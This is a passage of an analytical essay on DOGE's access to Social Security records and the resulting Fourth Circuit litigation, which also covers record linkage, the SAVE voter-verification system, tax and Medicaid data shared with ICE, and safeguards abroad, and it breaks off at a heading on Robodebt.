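At a hearing in August, Hollander said that "the horse has left the barn", according to the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026). She then put the case on hold until the appeal was over. The Fourth Circuit took ten more months to rule. By then, every member of the DOGE team that the temporary stay was meant to help had left SSA.

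### Is access an injury if nobody misuses it?

To sue in federal court, people need standing, which means they must have suffered a concrete injury or be about to. The injury doesn't have to be financial, but it has to resemble a harm that courts have traditionally recognized. The groups compared DOGE's access to "intrusion upon seclusion", the legal term for prying into someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Examples include opening someone's mail or going through their wallet.

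In April 2026, nine of the Fourth Circuit's 15 judges accepted the comparison. Judge Toby Heytens wrote for them that the prying is itself the injury, so victims don't have to show that the snooper shared or used what he learned. The government had argued that because the groups don't mind other SSA employees seeing these records, they can't be harmed when DOGE staff see them. Heytens replied with the example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient to write down his darkest thoughts, then hands the journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has good reason to sue, even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office.

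Richardson and five other judges thought that prying hurts people because they know someone is targeting them. He thought the groups had shown only that a few more officials could open a vast database that dozens of SSA employees could already open. Heytens answered that a trespasser is still trespassing when the owner isn't home, and that invading the privacy of millions is no better than invading one person's.

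Heytens's example is stronger than the facts of the case, because the janitor read the journal, while DOGE staff probably never looked at most people's records. But under Richardson's rule, people could sue only if they knew someone had looked them up. They could usually learn that only from the agency's logs, so an agency that kept poor logs would be harder to sue.

The outcome of this dispute also determines how early a judge can act. If unlawful access is itself an injury, she can step in before anyone misuses the records. Otherwise, she has to wait for the misuse that the lawsuit was supposed to prevent, or at least for good evidence that it is coming.

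### Why the groups lost anyway

A different set of nine judges vacated the injunction in the same decision. Only Heytens, Chief Judge Albert Diaz and Judge Pamela Harris were in both majorities. These three thought the groups had shown an injury, but not the irreparable injury that a preliminary injunction requires. If the groups eventually won, the court might award them damages under the Privacy Act or order DOGE staff to destroy the data, so the three judges saw no need to act early.

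The other six judges agreed that the harm was not irreparable, but their main reason was that the Supreme Court had already stayed the same injunction. Only those six considered themselves bound by the stay, though MeriTalk (2026) reports this as the Fourth Circuit's view. Heytens did not go that far but did count the stay against the groups, observing that a suspended injunction "cannot currently protect anyone from anything". Neither the Supreme Court nor the Fourth Circuit decided whether the access was lawful.

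King and five others dissented. He thought that money could not make up for an invasion of privacy on this scale and that an order at the end of the case would come too late. He also objected that Heytens judged the injunction on the record Hollander had when she issued it, even though the government had admitted in January 2026 that it had given her inaccurate information. King would have upheld the injunction on the corrected record, and thought that if his colleagues would not do that, they should at least have let Hollander decide again.

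Heytens was applying an ordinary rule of appeals. He called the admissions "alarming" and left Hollander free to consider them. But the rule hurt the groups, who had warned in 2025 that DOGE staff might misuse or leak the data. Hollander had found that warning too speculative to justify an injunction. The government's admissions made it look much less speculative, but they came too late to use in the appeal.

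The judges also argued about how to calculate a plaintiff's chance of winning. In *AFT v. Bessent*, Richardson had pointed out that a plaintiff who must win five independent issues, with a 75 percent chance on each, has a 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, chance of winning them all. A judge who looked at the issues one at a time might think that the plaintiff was likely to win. Suits over data access tend to raise many issues. The groups had to show standing, a final agency action, a right to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, DOGE's lack of need for the records, and irreparable harm.

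Richardson's calculation is right if the issues are independent, but often they aren't. If all five issues always went the same way, the chance of winning them all would be 75 percent, the same as for any one of them. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Heytens's majority told trial judges not to multiply the probabilities, partly because nobody can reliably tell a 75 percent chance from a 70 percent one. That will make it somewhat easier to get an early order against an agency in the Fourth Circuit.

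### Two whistleblowers' allegations

In late August 2025, Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, sent a disclosure to members of Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints from federal employees. He alleged that shortly after the Supreme Court's stay, DOGE staff authorized themselves to copy the Numident, SSA's master file on the more than 450 million Social Security numbers it has issued. According to Borges, they put the copy on a cloud server that they controlled and the agency could not oversee. FedScoop reports that the file contains the information people give when applying for a Social Security card, including their address, place of birth, and parents' names and Social Security numbers.

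CPO Magazine's *Whistleblower Report Claims DOGE Uploaded Social Security Data to Vulnerable Cloud Server* notes that Borges did not claim hackers had found the copy. The Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* reports that SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate the agency had no evidence that anyone had accessed, leaked, hacked or shared the Numident without authorization. Both men could be right, because a copy can sit outside an agency's oversight for months without hackers finding it. Borges had no access to the server, so he couldn't check whether they had.

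A second, anonymous whistleblower complained to SSA's inspector general in January 2026 about a former DOGE software engineer at SSA who had moved to a government contractor in October 2025. According to the complaint, he told coworkers that he had two of the agency's restricted databases, at least one on a thumb drive, and planned to share them with his new employer. The Washington Post reviewed the complaint and spoke to the whistleblower. The government stressed that the newspaper had not independently confirmed the claims, and Judge Harvie Wilkinson criticized King for discussing them before anyone had tested them.

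The inspector general told Congress on 6 March 2026 that it was reviewing the second complaint, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). It had reported no findings by then. Senators had asked it in November 2025 to review Borges's disclosures too, and they were still asking in February, according to the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

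### What the government admitted

The best evidence comes from the government itself. On 16 January 2026, Justice Department lawyers filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the groups, forwarded to the Fourth Circuit. SSA had been reviewing records of its former DOGE team, and it reported several things that Hollander had not known in 2025:

1. An unapproved server: from 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE staff used links to share data through Cloudflare, an outside company that SSA had not approved for storing its data. SSA doesn't know exactly what they shared or whether it is still there.
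2. An encrypted file: on 3 March, a DOGE team member emailed a file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis, a senior adviser at DOGE's central organization, and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Department of Labor. SSA believes that it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but the agency can't open it and doesn't know whether Davis or the other employee had the password.
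3. Late compliance: one team member was still searching the Numident at about 9:30 on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's restraining order. SSA cut off the team's access around noon and certified to her that it had done so.
4. New permissions: SSA gave two team members access to personal data after the order. One never used it. The other had it from 9 April to 11 June, through a profile for call center statistics, and SSA doesn't know whether he looked at anyone's information.
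5. A voter data agreement: a political advocacy group asked two team members to analyze state voter rolls. Its stated aim was to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group as an SSA employee and returned it on 24 March.

SSA did not revoke the call center permission until five days after the Supreme Court lifted the ban on it, so the injunction never cut off that account's access.

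These admissions are narrower than some accounts of them. The government described the conduct as "potentially" contrary to SSA policy or to the restraining order, while Peters (2026), a senator who wants a full investigation, wrote that the agency had admitted violating the order. SSA has not seen evidence that the advocacy group received any of its data. It still maintains that DOGE's central organization never had access to its record systems, because receiving a file by email isn't the same as logging in. That is technically true, but the file still exposed people's addresses.

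King concluded in dissent that the DOGE staff were "rogue actors whose activities are hidden from SSA itself", but no court has made such a finding. Still, the voter data agreement is the clearest evidence in the case of a purpose beyond the official one. SSA had told Hollander that the team's goal was to detect fraud, waste and abuse in Social Security programs, and a plan to overturn state elections is unrelated to that goal.

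It is poor evidence of a plan from above, though. SSA found no sign that its employees outside the team knew about the agreement. In December 2025 it referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel as two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. Most of what the public now knows comes from the agency's own review. But that review began seven months after the events, and SSA's lawyers took another three months to tell the court what it had found. By then the Supreme Court had ruled and the Fourth Circuit had heard the appeal.

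The sharing admitted by the government took place in March 2025, before the Supreme Court's stay, so the stay did not cause it. The Cloudflare links were in use from the day the groups asked for an emergency order until three days before Hollander granted one. Her order ran to 137 pages, and she could hardly have written it much faster. Borges, by contrast, alleges that the copying took place in the weeks after the stay. If he is right, DOGE staff did something that Hollander's injunction would have prohibited.

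### Treasury, Labor and Education

Trial judges in Washington refused to issue early orders in suits against the Treasury, the Department of Labor and the Department of Education. They gave much the same reasons as Heytens, who cited all three decisions. Only the Treasury suit has produced a final ruling. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge in the Labor case plans to make the agencies disclose more.

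| Agency | Request for an early order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Refused in 2025, because the court could order staff to destroy the data later | The government won in March 2026, because the unions had not shown a final agency action |
| Labor | Refused in June 2025, because damages might be available later | No winner yet. Labor says its last DOGE staff had left by fall 2025, but the Department of Health and Human Services, a defendant in the same suit, says its DOGE work continues |
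| Education | Refused in a students' suit in 2025. In *AFT v. Bessent*, a judge granted one, and the Fourth Circuit suspended it in April 2025 | The Fourth Circuit ruled for the government in *AFT v. Bessent*, but in April 2026 the full court rejected the panel's reasoning on standing |

Other suits over the Treasury's data have gone further. FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access* reports that a judge in Virginia let a suit over Treasury and OPM records proceed. *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge in Washington refused to reconsider his decision to let a proposed class action over federal employees' data go ahead.

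Courts have seldom stopped DOGE's access for long, but have also seldom approved it. In most of these cases, judges decided whether to block access while the case continued. By the time they reach the question of whether the access was legal, the DOGE staff have often left.

### What can a court still undo?

SSA took about four days to withdraw the DOGE team's permissions after Hollander's restraining order. Permissions are easy to withdraw, but an official can restore them just as quickly. Now that the injunction has been vacated, Hollander's orders would not prevent SSA from giving a new team the same access.

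Copies of the data are harder for a court to undo. Hollander could order people to delete the data they hold, and they might obey, but she would have to know who they are. Heytens thought a deletion order could work because, on the original record, SSA had opened its data only to a small group within the government. A court can no longer assume the data stayed within that group, because it may also be on an outside company's server and, if the second whistleblower is right, on a thumb drive.

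On 21 April 2026, the Social Security Administration told Hollander that the case was moot. It argued that she could no longer do anything useful, because the DOGE team had left and the groups had not asked for damages. Eleven days earlier, the Fourth Circuit had thrown out her injunction because damages or a deletion order might come later. If courts accepted both arguments in every case, an agency could give people unlawful access, wait for them to finish and never face a ruling. But the groups can still try to amend their complaint, and a deletion order would be useful if any copies remain.

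The precedents will outlast the DOGE team. People in the Fourth Circuit's states can now sue over unauthorized access without proving misuse, which strengthens their position against any future administration. But the Supreme Court's stay will make judges more reluctant to block access while a case continues. The Court gave no reasons for the stay, so nobody knows how far it extends, and the Fourth Circuit's judges disagree about how much weight to give it. More people will probably be able to sue, but they will wait a long time for a ruling.

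Whether anyone has really undone the access at SSA depends mainly on five kinds of record:

1. Permission history shows when each account gained and lost access to each system. It has to cover shared workspaces and tools that connect to other databases, because SSA left some of those off the list it gave Hollander in March 2025.
2. Search logs show whose records a person looked up and when. SSA could time the last Numident search to about 9:30 a.m., but it couldn't say whether anyone had seen personal data through the call center profile.
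3. Transfer logs show downloads, email attachments, uploads to outside sites and files saved to removable drives. An agency could use them to check the thumb drive allegation, provided that the engineer used a government computer.
4. An inventory of copies lists every place where the data went, including cloud servers. Someone other than the people who made the copies has to keep it, and has to be able to see the logs on those servers.
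5. Deletion records show that a particular copy is gone. For the Cloudflare data, SSA would need the company's records as well as its own.

A log that shows no misuse is weak evidence if the people under review could change it or, as federal employees have claimed about DOGE staff, switch logging off. Even complete logs can't rule out that someone photographed a screen, or copied the data to a private computer and then made a second copy there. For those possibilities, a court has to rely on sworn testimony.

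The groups may get some of this evidence. In April 2026 Hollander lifted the hold on the case and let them demand documents, written answers and depositions. The government asked her to reverse this, arguing that the groups had sued over the granting of access, not over what DOGE staff did with it. She refused on 26 June (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Order*, 2026).

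## Does linking databases give government new power over people?

DOGE's alleged copy of the Social Security master file worried people partly because of the Social Security numbers in it. Banks, employers, tax officials and health programs all record these numbers, so anyone with a person's number can find that person in each institution's files. The government already holds most of this information, so the dispute is over what linking it adds.

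### How two records become one

Suppose a tax office has a record of a woman's address and what she owes, an immigration agency has the date she became a citizen, and a county has her on its voter roll. If all three have her Social Security number, a computer can match her records. The combined record contains no new facts, but an official can now list every naturalized citizen on the county's voter roll who owes back taxes, which none of the three agencies could have done alone.

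When files don't share an identifying number, the computer has to compare details such as names and birth dates. Fellegi and Sunter described the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each detail, let m be the chance that two records of the same person agree on it, and u the chance that records of two different people do. Dividing m by u gives the weight of a match on that detail. If the details are independent, the weights can be multiplied.

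In an invented case, 1 person in 1,000 has a certain surname, 1 in 25,000 has a certain birth date and half are women. If there are no typing errors, m is 1 for each detail, and the combined weight is 1,000 × 25,000 × 2, or 50 million. In a database of 50 million people, about one stranger will match on all three details by chance, so a search may return two women with nothing to show which is the right one. A birthplace that only 1 person in 100 shares would usually distinguish them.

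In real records, personal details are often not independent. People from the same immigrant community may share both surnames and birthplaces, and US records list 1 January as the birthday of many refugees who don't know their real one. False matches therefore tend to affect some groups more than others. An ID number shared across databases avoids most false matches, but it can still link the right person to outdated information.

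### What a small error rate does

In another invented example, the government checks the records of 50 million lawful people. The match is right about 99.5 percent of them but wrongly flags the other 250,000. If the file also contains 50,000 ineligible people and the match catches 45,000 of them, about 85 percent of all the flags are wrong.

Better software helps less than one might expect. An error rate of 0.01 percent would produce only 5,000 false flags, but one flag in ten would still be wrong because almost everyone in the file is lawful.

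The harm depends on what a flag triggers:

| What a flag triggers | What happens to the 250,000 lawful people |
|---|---|
| A clerk spends ten minutes rechecking the file | Most never hear about it, and the agency spends about 42,000 hours |
| A letter asks for proof within 30 days, and one person in ten misses the deadline | 25,000 lose a benefit or a right |
| The software cancels the benefit or right at once | All 250,000 lose it until they notice and appeal |
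| Officers visit people at home, and have time for 5,000 visits | Fewer than 5,000 get a visit, and someone chooses which ones |

Home visits affect the fewest people but leave the most room for abuse. If an agency flags far more people than its officers can visit, it has a plausible reason to visit almost anyone on the list, so whoever chooses the names could target opponents.

### From the National Data Center to "information silos"

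Americans debated a version of this question in the 1960s. In 1965, a committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data center that would bring agencies' records together for research. Supporters of what became known as the National Data Center said it would be used to produce statistics, not to look into individuals. But the center would have to identify each person to join their records from different agencies. Members of Congress held hearings in 1966, where critics warned that the government would end up with a dossier on everyone, whatever the researchers intended. Congress never approved the center, and the Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of the same worries.

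On 20 March 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agency head full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems, and to let agencies share and consolidate records. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change any guidance that hindered this. The order also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases.

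The order requires agencies to act consistently with the law and does not create a central database. Its stated aim of stopping fraud is sensible, given how much GAO thinks the government loses to it. But fraud investigators are looking for individuals, whereas the 1960s planners wanted totals and had to promise to ignore individuals. The order also reversed the default inside government, so that officials who once needed a reason to share records now needed a legal reason to refuse.

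### SAVE, from benefit checks to voter rolls

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, began as a way to check immigrants' claims to public benefits. The government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) says Congress required a system for verifying immigration status in 1986. SAVE was originally a tool for searching other federal databases, not a database itself, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*.

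In March 2025 Trump signed another order, on elections, that directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to change SAVE. DHS added records of natural-born citizens, connected SAVE to Social Security records, and let users search in bulk, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. Clerks had previously looked up individual immigrants who had applied for something, but now a state could submit its whole voter roll, including the many citizens, most of the roll, who hadn't applied for anything. Election officials in at least 25 states have used SAVE, which has checked 67 million registrations, according to UA.News' *US Supreme Court allows states to use SAVE database*, which relays France 24 and AP.

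Several Texas counties followed up on the people SAVE had flagged as noncitizens. Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026) cites a ProPublica and Texas Tribune finding that 12 of 84 people in Denton County, or 14 percent, proved they were citizens. Across all the Texas counties that reported results, the figure was over 5 percent. In Travis County, it was at least 10 percent of 97 people and possibly as much as 21 percent, UA.News reports. These are minimums, because a citizen who never answers the county's letter is still counted as a noncitizen. Naturalized Americans are the most likely to be falsely flagged, since the records often miss the date they became citizens.

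These percentages describe only people SAVE had already flagged. In seven states, SAVE checked about 35 million voters and flagged about 4,200, or 1 in 8,000, Latina Lista reports. If the Texas error rates held there, about 200 to 600 of those flagged would be citizens. The system's defenders could fairly call that accurate for a government database. But SAVE is a poor tool for removing people from the rolls automatically, because so few noncitizens are registered that even rare mistakes make up a noticeable share of the flags.

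Citizens have lost their voter registrations, although the government says a flag from SAVE is not a final finding. When a state searches by Social Security number, SAVE returns one of three results: the person is a citizen, the person is dead, or more information is required, according to the *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026). The Supreme Court's majority wrote that when SAVE can't confirm citizenship, officials must contact the voter and ask for proof, Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* reports. But one newly naturalized Texan lost her registration without knowing it. Anthony Nel of Denton County got a letter giving him 30 days to prove he was a citizen, but his passport had expired. By the time he renewed it two months later, the county had canceled his registration, which he eventually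 got back.

### From a voter roll to a knock at the door

States chose whether to use SAVE, but the Justice Department then demanded full voter rolls from 49 states so that it could run them through SAVE itself and tell the states whom to remove. Most states resisted, and by October 2026 the department had lost at least 23 suits against them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). The department gave the rolls it obtained to Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

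KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026) describes how armed officers from that agency visited people's homes to ask about illegal voting in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. A whistleblower at the immigration service alleged that staff had rushed the matching and that the target list included citizens. An official at the service replied that his team reviews records by hand before referring anyone, but he acknowledged a "low possibility" of misidentifying citizens. According to Scripps News' *Judge reins in armed ICE agents investigating voter fraud*, the government conceded that similar names, incomplete records and clerical errors could make the list inaccurate. The judge wrote that some of the data came from "unknown artificial intelligence tools".

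An immigrant who once filled in a form to get food stamps could hardly have expected that SAVE, the system used to check it, would lead officers to ask whether she had voted. The change took about a year and a half, mostly in small steps, each made easier by the work already done for the one before. This is how Volokh's cost-lowering slippery slope is supposed to work, and SAVE is a better example of it than anything at OPM. It is a less clear example of drift, though, because the president ordered the first step with elections in mind.

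The administration sometimes went beyond the evidence in using the data. In October it claimed to have found 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on California's rolls, nearly five times as many as SAVE had flagged in those seven states. Joffe-Block (2026), in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*, says that the numbers the administration had publicized since the summer turned out to be grossly inflated. The Justice Department sued to stop California from counting the ballots of voters whose citizenship nobody had verified, and lost. It dropped the suit after the election but kept its grand jury subpoenas to county officials.

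All this had little effect on who could vote in the midterms. Federal law bars states from systematically purging their voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election, and the courts blocked much of the rest. States can now resume bulk checks.

Judges disagree about whether the new SAVE is legal. In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. In July she noted that, according to its own records, DHS had recognized that the changes did not comply with the Privacy Act (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026)). An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, so SAVE can keep running until the appeals are over (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026)). The majority thought the government would probably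 win because a 1996 statute entitles DHS to request this kind of information. Justice Jackson objected that the Court had never interpreted the provisions before and was doing so without full briefing or argument.

Even if Sooknanan's ruling survives, the changes to SAVE may be hard to undo. Florida and several other states sued DHS over how SAVE worked, and DHS settled by agreeing to keep the bulk uploads and Social Security searches, according to EPIC, a privacy group that is a plaintiff in the case before Sooknanan. A later administration that wanted the old system back might first have to get out of that agreement.

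### Tax and medical records for immigration enforcement

People give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their addresses so that it can collect taxes. After Watergate, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax information with other agencies unless those agencies met strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations, and in the summer of 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used it to request the last known addresses of 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country illegally.

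The law requires ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer whose information it requests. According to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026), the IRS's software only checked that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which didn't have to be a real ZIP code. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that some entries read "unknown address" or "not provided", and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million requests. The IRS sent back 47,289 records, a little under 4 percent of the number ICE requested.

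On 8 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit kept in place an injunction against this procedure. The judges objected to automatic review of millions of records with no check that each request met the legal requirements. ICE can still get an address for a genuine criminal investigation. The judges called the government's complaint that the injunction would hinder law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

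DOGE also seems to have been involved. In August, another court ordered it to disclose its internal communications about the arrangement, and the administration has been trying to delay the disclosure, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rules Trump’s Defense of IRS-ICE Agreement Is “Weak Sauce”*.

Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, collects addresses to enroll patients and pay for their treatment. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let health officials give ICE some details about immigrants without lawful status, including their addresses and birth dates. But in January the officials sent much more, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. ICE then passed improperly shared data to Palantir, a data analytics company, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

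The most detailed account of what followed is *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*, which relays NPR's reporting and the court filings. It appeared on Attack of the Fanboy, a site better known for covering video games. Palantir, which runs an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport, says it has purged the Medicaid file. Health officials later re-sent the file to ICE by mistake, and ICE deleted it. A day later, ICE found that six of its users still had the January copy. An ICE official said under oath that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement, but he could not promise that ICE had found every version.

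Defenders can point out that enforcing immigration law is a legitimate government job, and that an address is the same information whichever agency collected it. But tax collection and health care depend on people's willingness to give accurate information. An immigrant who thinks a clinic will tell ICE where she lives may stay away, and neither agency would count that as a harm of the data match.

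The courts had reached these points by November 2026, except in the Medicaid case, where the latest order dates from September:

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| States' use of the expanded SAVE | Continues under the Supreme Court's stay while the government appeals |
| The Justice Department's collection of voter rolls | Sooknanan set the program aside in October, and the department has appealed |
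| Federal lists of supposed noncitizens for election officials | A second Washington judge ruled them unlawful on the eve of the election, and the government could appeal |
| Home visits about illegal voting | A California judge restricted them in nine states, but only through election night |
| Tax addresses for ICE | The injunction remains in force while the case continues |
| Medicaid data for ICE | Chhabria still limits it, and told 22 states and the government to agree on the scope, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* |

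### What a list of opponents did in Venezuela

None of these cases shows American officials choosing targets by their politics. Venezuela is the best place to look for evidence of what happens when a government has its opponents' names.

In 2003, several million Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez, and they had to give their national identity numbers. Early the next year, a pro-Chávez legislator, Luis Tascón, published the signers' names online. The government later distributed a program called Maisanta, which let officials enter a person's identity number and see whether that person had signed. Maisanta covered about 12 million registered voters and also recorded who took part in the government's social programs. People soon reported losing public jobs or being refused documents because they had signed.

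Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, tested whether those stories were part of a broader pattern. They matched the Maisanta data to Venezuela's household surveys, which ask about work and pay. The surveys did not give names, so the economists matched people by details such as birth date and sex. They then compared signers with other voters before and after the government released the list. Signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

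Because the study compares changes in pay rather than levels, constant differences between Chávez's opponents and supporters can't explain why the opponents' pay fell after 2004. Something else that hurt opponents at the same time could explain it, such as a rise in public spending that mainly benefited his supporters. But some of the matches must have been wrong, which would mix non-signers in with the signers and make the measured effect too small. The study can't show who ordered any particular dismissal. It is still much stronger evidence than most of what people cite on either side of the American debate, because it measures what happened to the people on the list.

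Maisanta needed only two or three files and an identity number, because one of the files recorded a political act. The number of databases a government links may therefore be a poor measure of the danger. About 30 US states let voters register with a party, and their voter files usually show which one. Anyone who linked those files to OPM's personnel records could sort much of the civil service by party. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, but parts of the government have sought both sets of records over the past two years.

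### Why linking has worked out differently in Estonia and the Nordic countries

Estonia links its citizens' records far more thoroughly than the United States does, and it remains a democracy. Every resident has a personal code. Each agency keeps its own database, and since 2001 agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. When the police need to know whether a driver has insurance, their system sends a signed request for that fact, and both sides keep a record of the exchange. The Nordic countries have used personal numbers for even longer, starting with Sweden in 1947. By 1981 Denmark could take a census entirely from government registers.

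The experience of Estonia and the Nordic countries refutes the claim that linking databases is enough to cause capture. It doesn't show that linking is safe everywhere, since trustworthy governments may have come first and made people willing to accept the registers. These countries also have competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, any of which could be the main reason they have avoided capture. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effects cleanly. Three safeguards are still plausible explanations, and each would address a different problem.

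The first is a log that citizens can read. Estonians can go online to see which institutions have looked at their data in many of the state's databases, then ask why. Norway offers some evidence that this changes behavior. Its tax lists are public, and in 2014 the government began letting people see who had looked them up. Searches fell by nearly 90 percent. But the people searching were mostly nosy neighbors, who had reason to be embarrassed. An officer with instructions from the top would have less reason to be, and police searches often have to stay secret for a while. Americans have no general right to see who inside an agency has opened their file, and the Privacy Act doesn't require the agency to keep an account of disclosures to employees who need the record for their work.

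Purpose limits are meant to constrain officials who are acting on instructions. In Estonia, the purpose and permitted contents of a state database must be set out in law or regulation. Nordic statistical offices receive identifiable records from across the government and join them, but they normally remove names before releasing data to researchers, and they don't send the joined files back to the tax office or the police. American planners might have got their data center in the 1960s if they had been able to guarantee a similar one-way flow.

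Independent regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate has punished police officers and medical staff who looked people up out of curiosity. European Union law requires every member state to have such a regulator, and Norway and Iceland follow the same rules. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, issues guidance on the Privacy Act.

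A determined government can get around a regulator too. Orbán's government ended the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner early, at the start of 2012. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that this was illegal, but by then a new authority had been running for more than two years.

In the American cases, purpose limits have worked best where Congress wrote them in detail. The tax code specifies what an agency must include in a request for someone's address, so judges could check the requests against the statute and find that they didn't comply. The rules for SAVE are looser, and judges reading the same statutes reached opposite conclusions. Even under the tax law, ICE had more than 47,000 records before a court intervened.

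## Do automated decisions move discretion to the top?

Once an agency can call up everything the government knows about a person, it can also let software decide her case. Scholars who fear capture expect this to move discretion to whoever writes the software's instructions. Parts of the Dutch government had made a similar change by 2002, using ordinary computers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions about student grants and speeding fines went from individual judgment to almost complete automation.

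### One student's grant in three kinds of office

In what Bovens and Zouridis call a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design it, manage it or answer questions about it.

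Suppose a Dutch shopkeeper's daughter applies for a student grant just after her parents' shop has failed. In a street-level office, an official estimates her parents' income because the shop kept poor accounts. He can phone her, or ask the dean of her college how she is doing. He may take pity on her and grant more than usual, or he may give her less than he would give a boy because she can sew her own clothes, as Dutch officials sometimes reasoned. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

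By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law that set out the assessment in detail, they lost even that role. Staff typed in the applicant's form, and the computer decided. If the form had no box for a circumstance such as a shop that had failed the month before, nobody considered it unless the applicant lodged a formal objection.

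The Dutch were building the system-level version when Bovens and Zouridis wrote. In this version, she enters her own details, and the system gets her parents' income from the tax office. Whether the failed shop counts depends on which year's income the designers set the system to use. They made that choice for every student at once, perhaps without considering a case like hers.

| Kind of office | Who decides her grant | Who can make an exception |
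|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who may know her | The same official, if his superior signs |
| Screen-level | The computer, from a form that staff type in | A few staff who handle objections |
| System-level | The designers, in advance | The designers, if they build one in. Otherwise she has to object or go to court |

If the designers of an automated system misread a rule, they can get everyone's cases wrong, not just the cases one official handles. The designers of the grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the law.

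Whether automated decisions move discretion to the top is debatable. Bovens and Zouridis say it goes to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who do not run the government. But a minister has far fewer of these people to instruct than there were case officials, so automation makes control from the top easier, even if nobody uses it for that purpose.

Nobody seems to have planned this. Dutch politicians approved the budgets and rule changes but never openly debated whether they wanted such agencies, and Bovens and Zouridis call the process "insidious". It is a good example of drift that didn't end in capture, since the Netherlands still holds competitive elections.

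Their account fits some kinds of government work better than others. Automation came most easily to large, centralized agencies that applied "if this, then that" laws to thousands of similar cases. The account left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would follow. Newer AI can read a letter and apply a vague standard such as "reasonable effort", so it could extend the change to decisions that the old software could not handle.

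### The case for taking discretion away

The examples of the sewing and the car also provide the best argument for automation. Software doesn't see how an applicant got to the office, and it can't do a favor for a cousin or take a bribe. In a town where one family runs the benefits office, a rule made in the capital may free people from local capture.

Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research that found decisions were legally sounder when software supported officials fully. Most mistakes came when the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too much. They suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three. That would weaken the case of agencies that defend their software by saying a human makes the final decision.

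Software concentrates the risk of bias, though. Suppose that 5 officials in 100 are prejudiced against shopkeepers, and about 5 percent of shopkeepers' children suffer for it. If one design team replaces all 100 officials and has a 5 percent chance of sharing that prejudice, the expected number of victims is the same, but there is now a 5 percent chance that all the children will suffer; otherwise none will. The single biased rule would be easier to find and correct than five biased officials, provided that someone outside the team can see the rule.

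Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that when nobody can say who is responsible for an automated decision, the cause is bad design of the software and the office. They want a clear line of human responsibility for every system, and staff who can check that it works. Bovens and Zouridis want agencies to put their decision trees online and add hardship clauses, which let staff depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result. If agencies did all this, automation could well make favoritism rarer. Two welfare scandals show what can happen without these safeguards.

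### Robodebt

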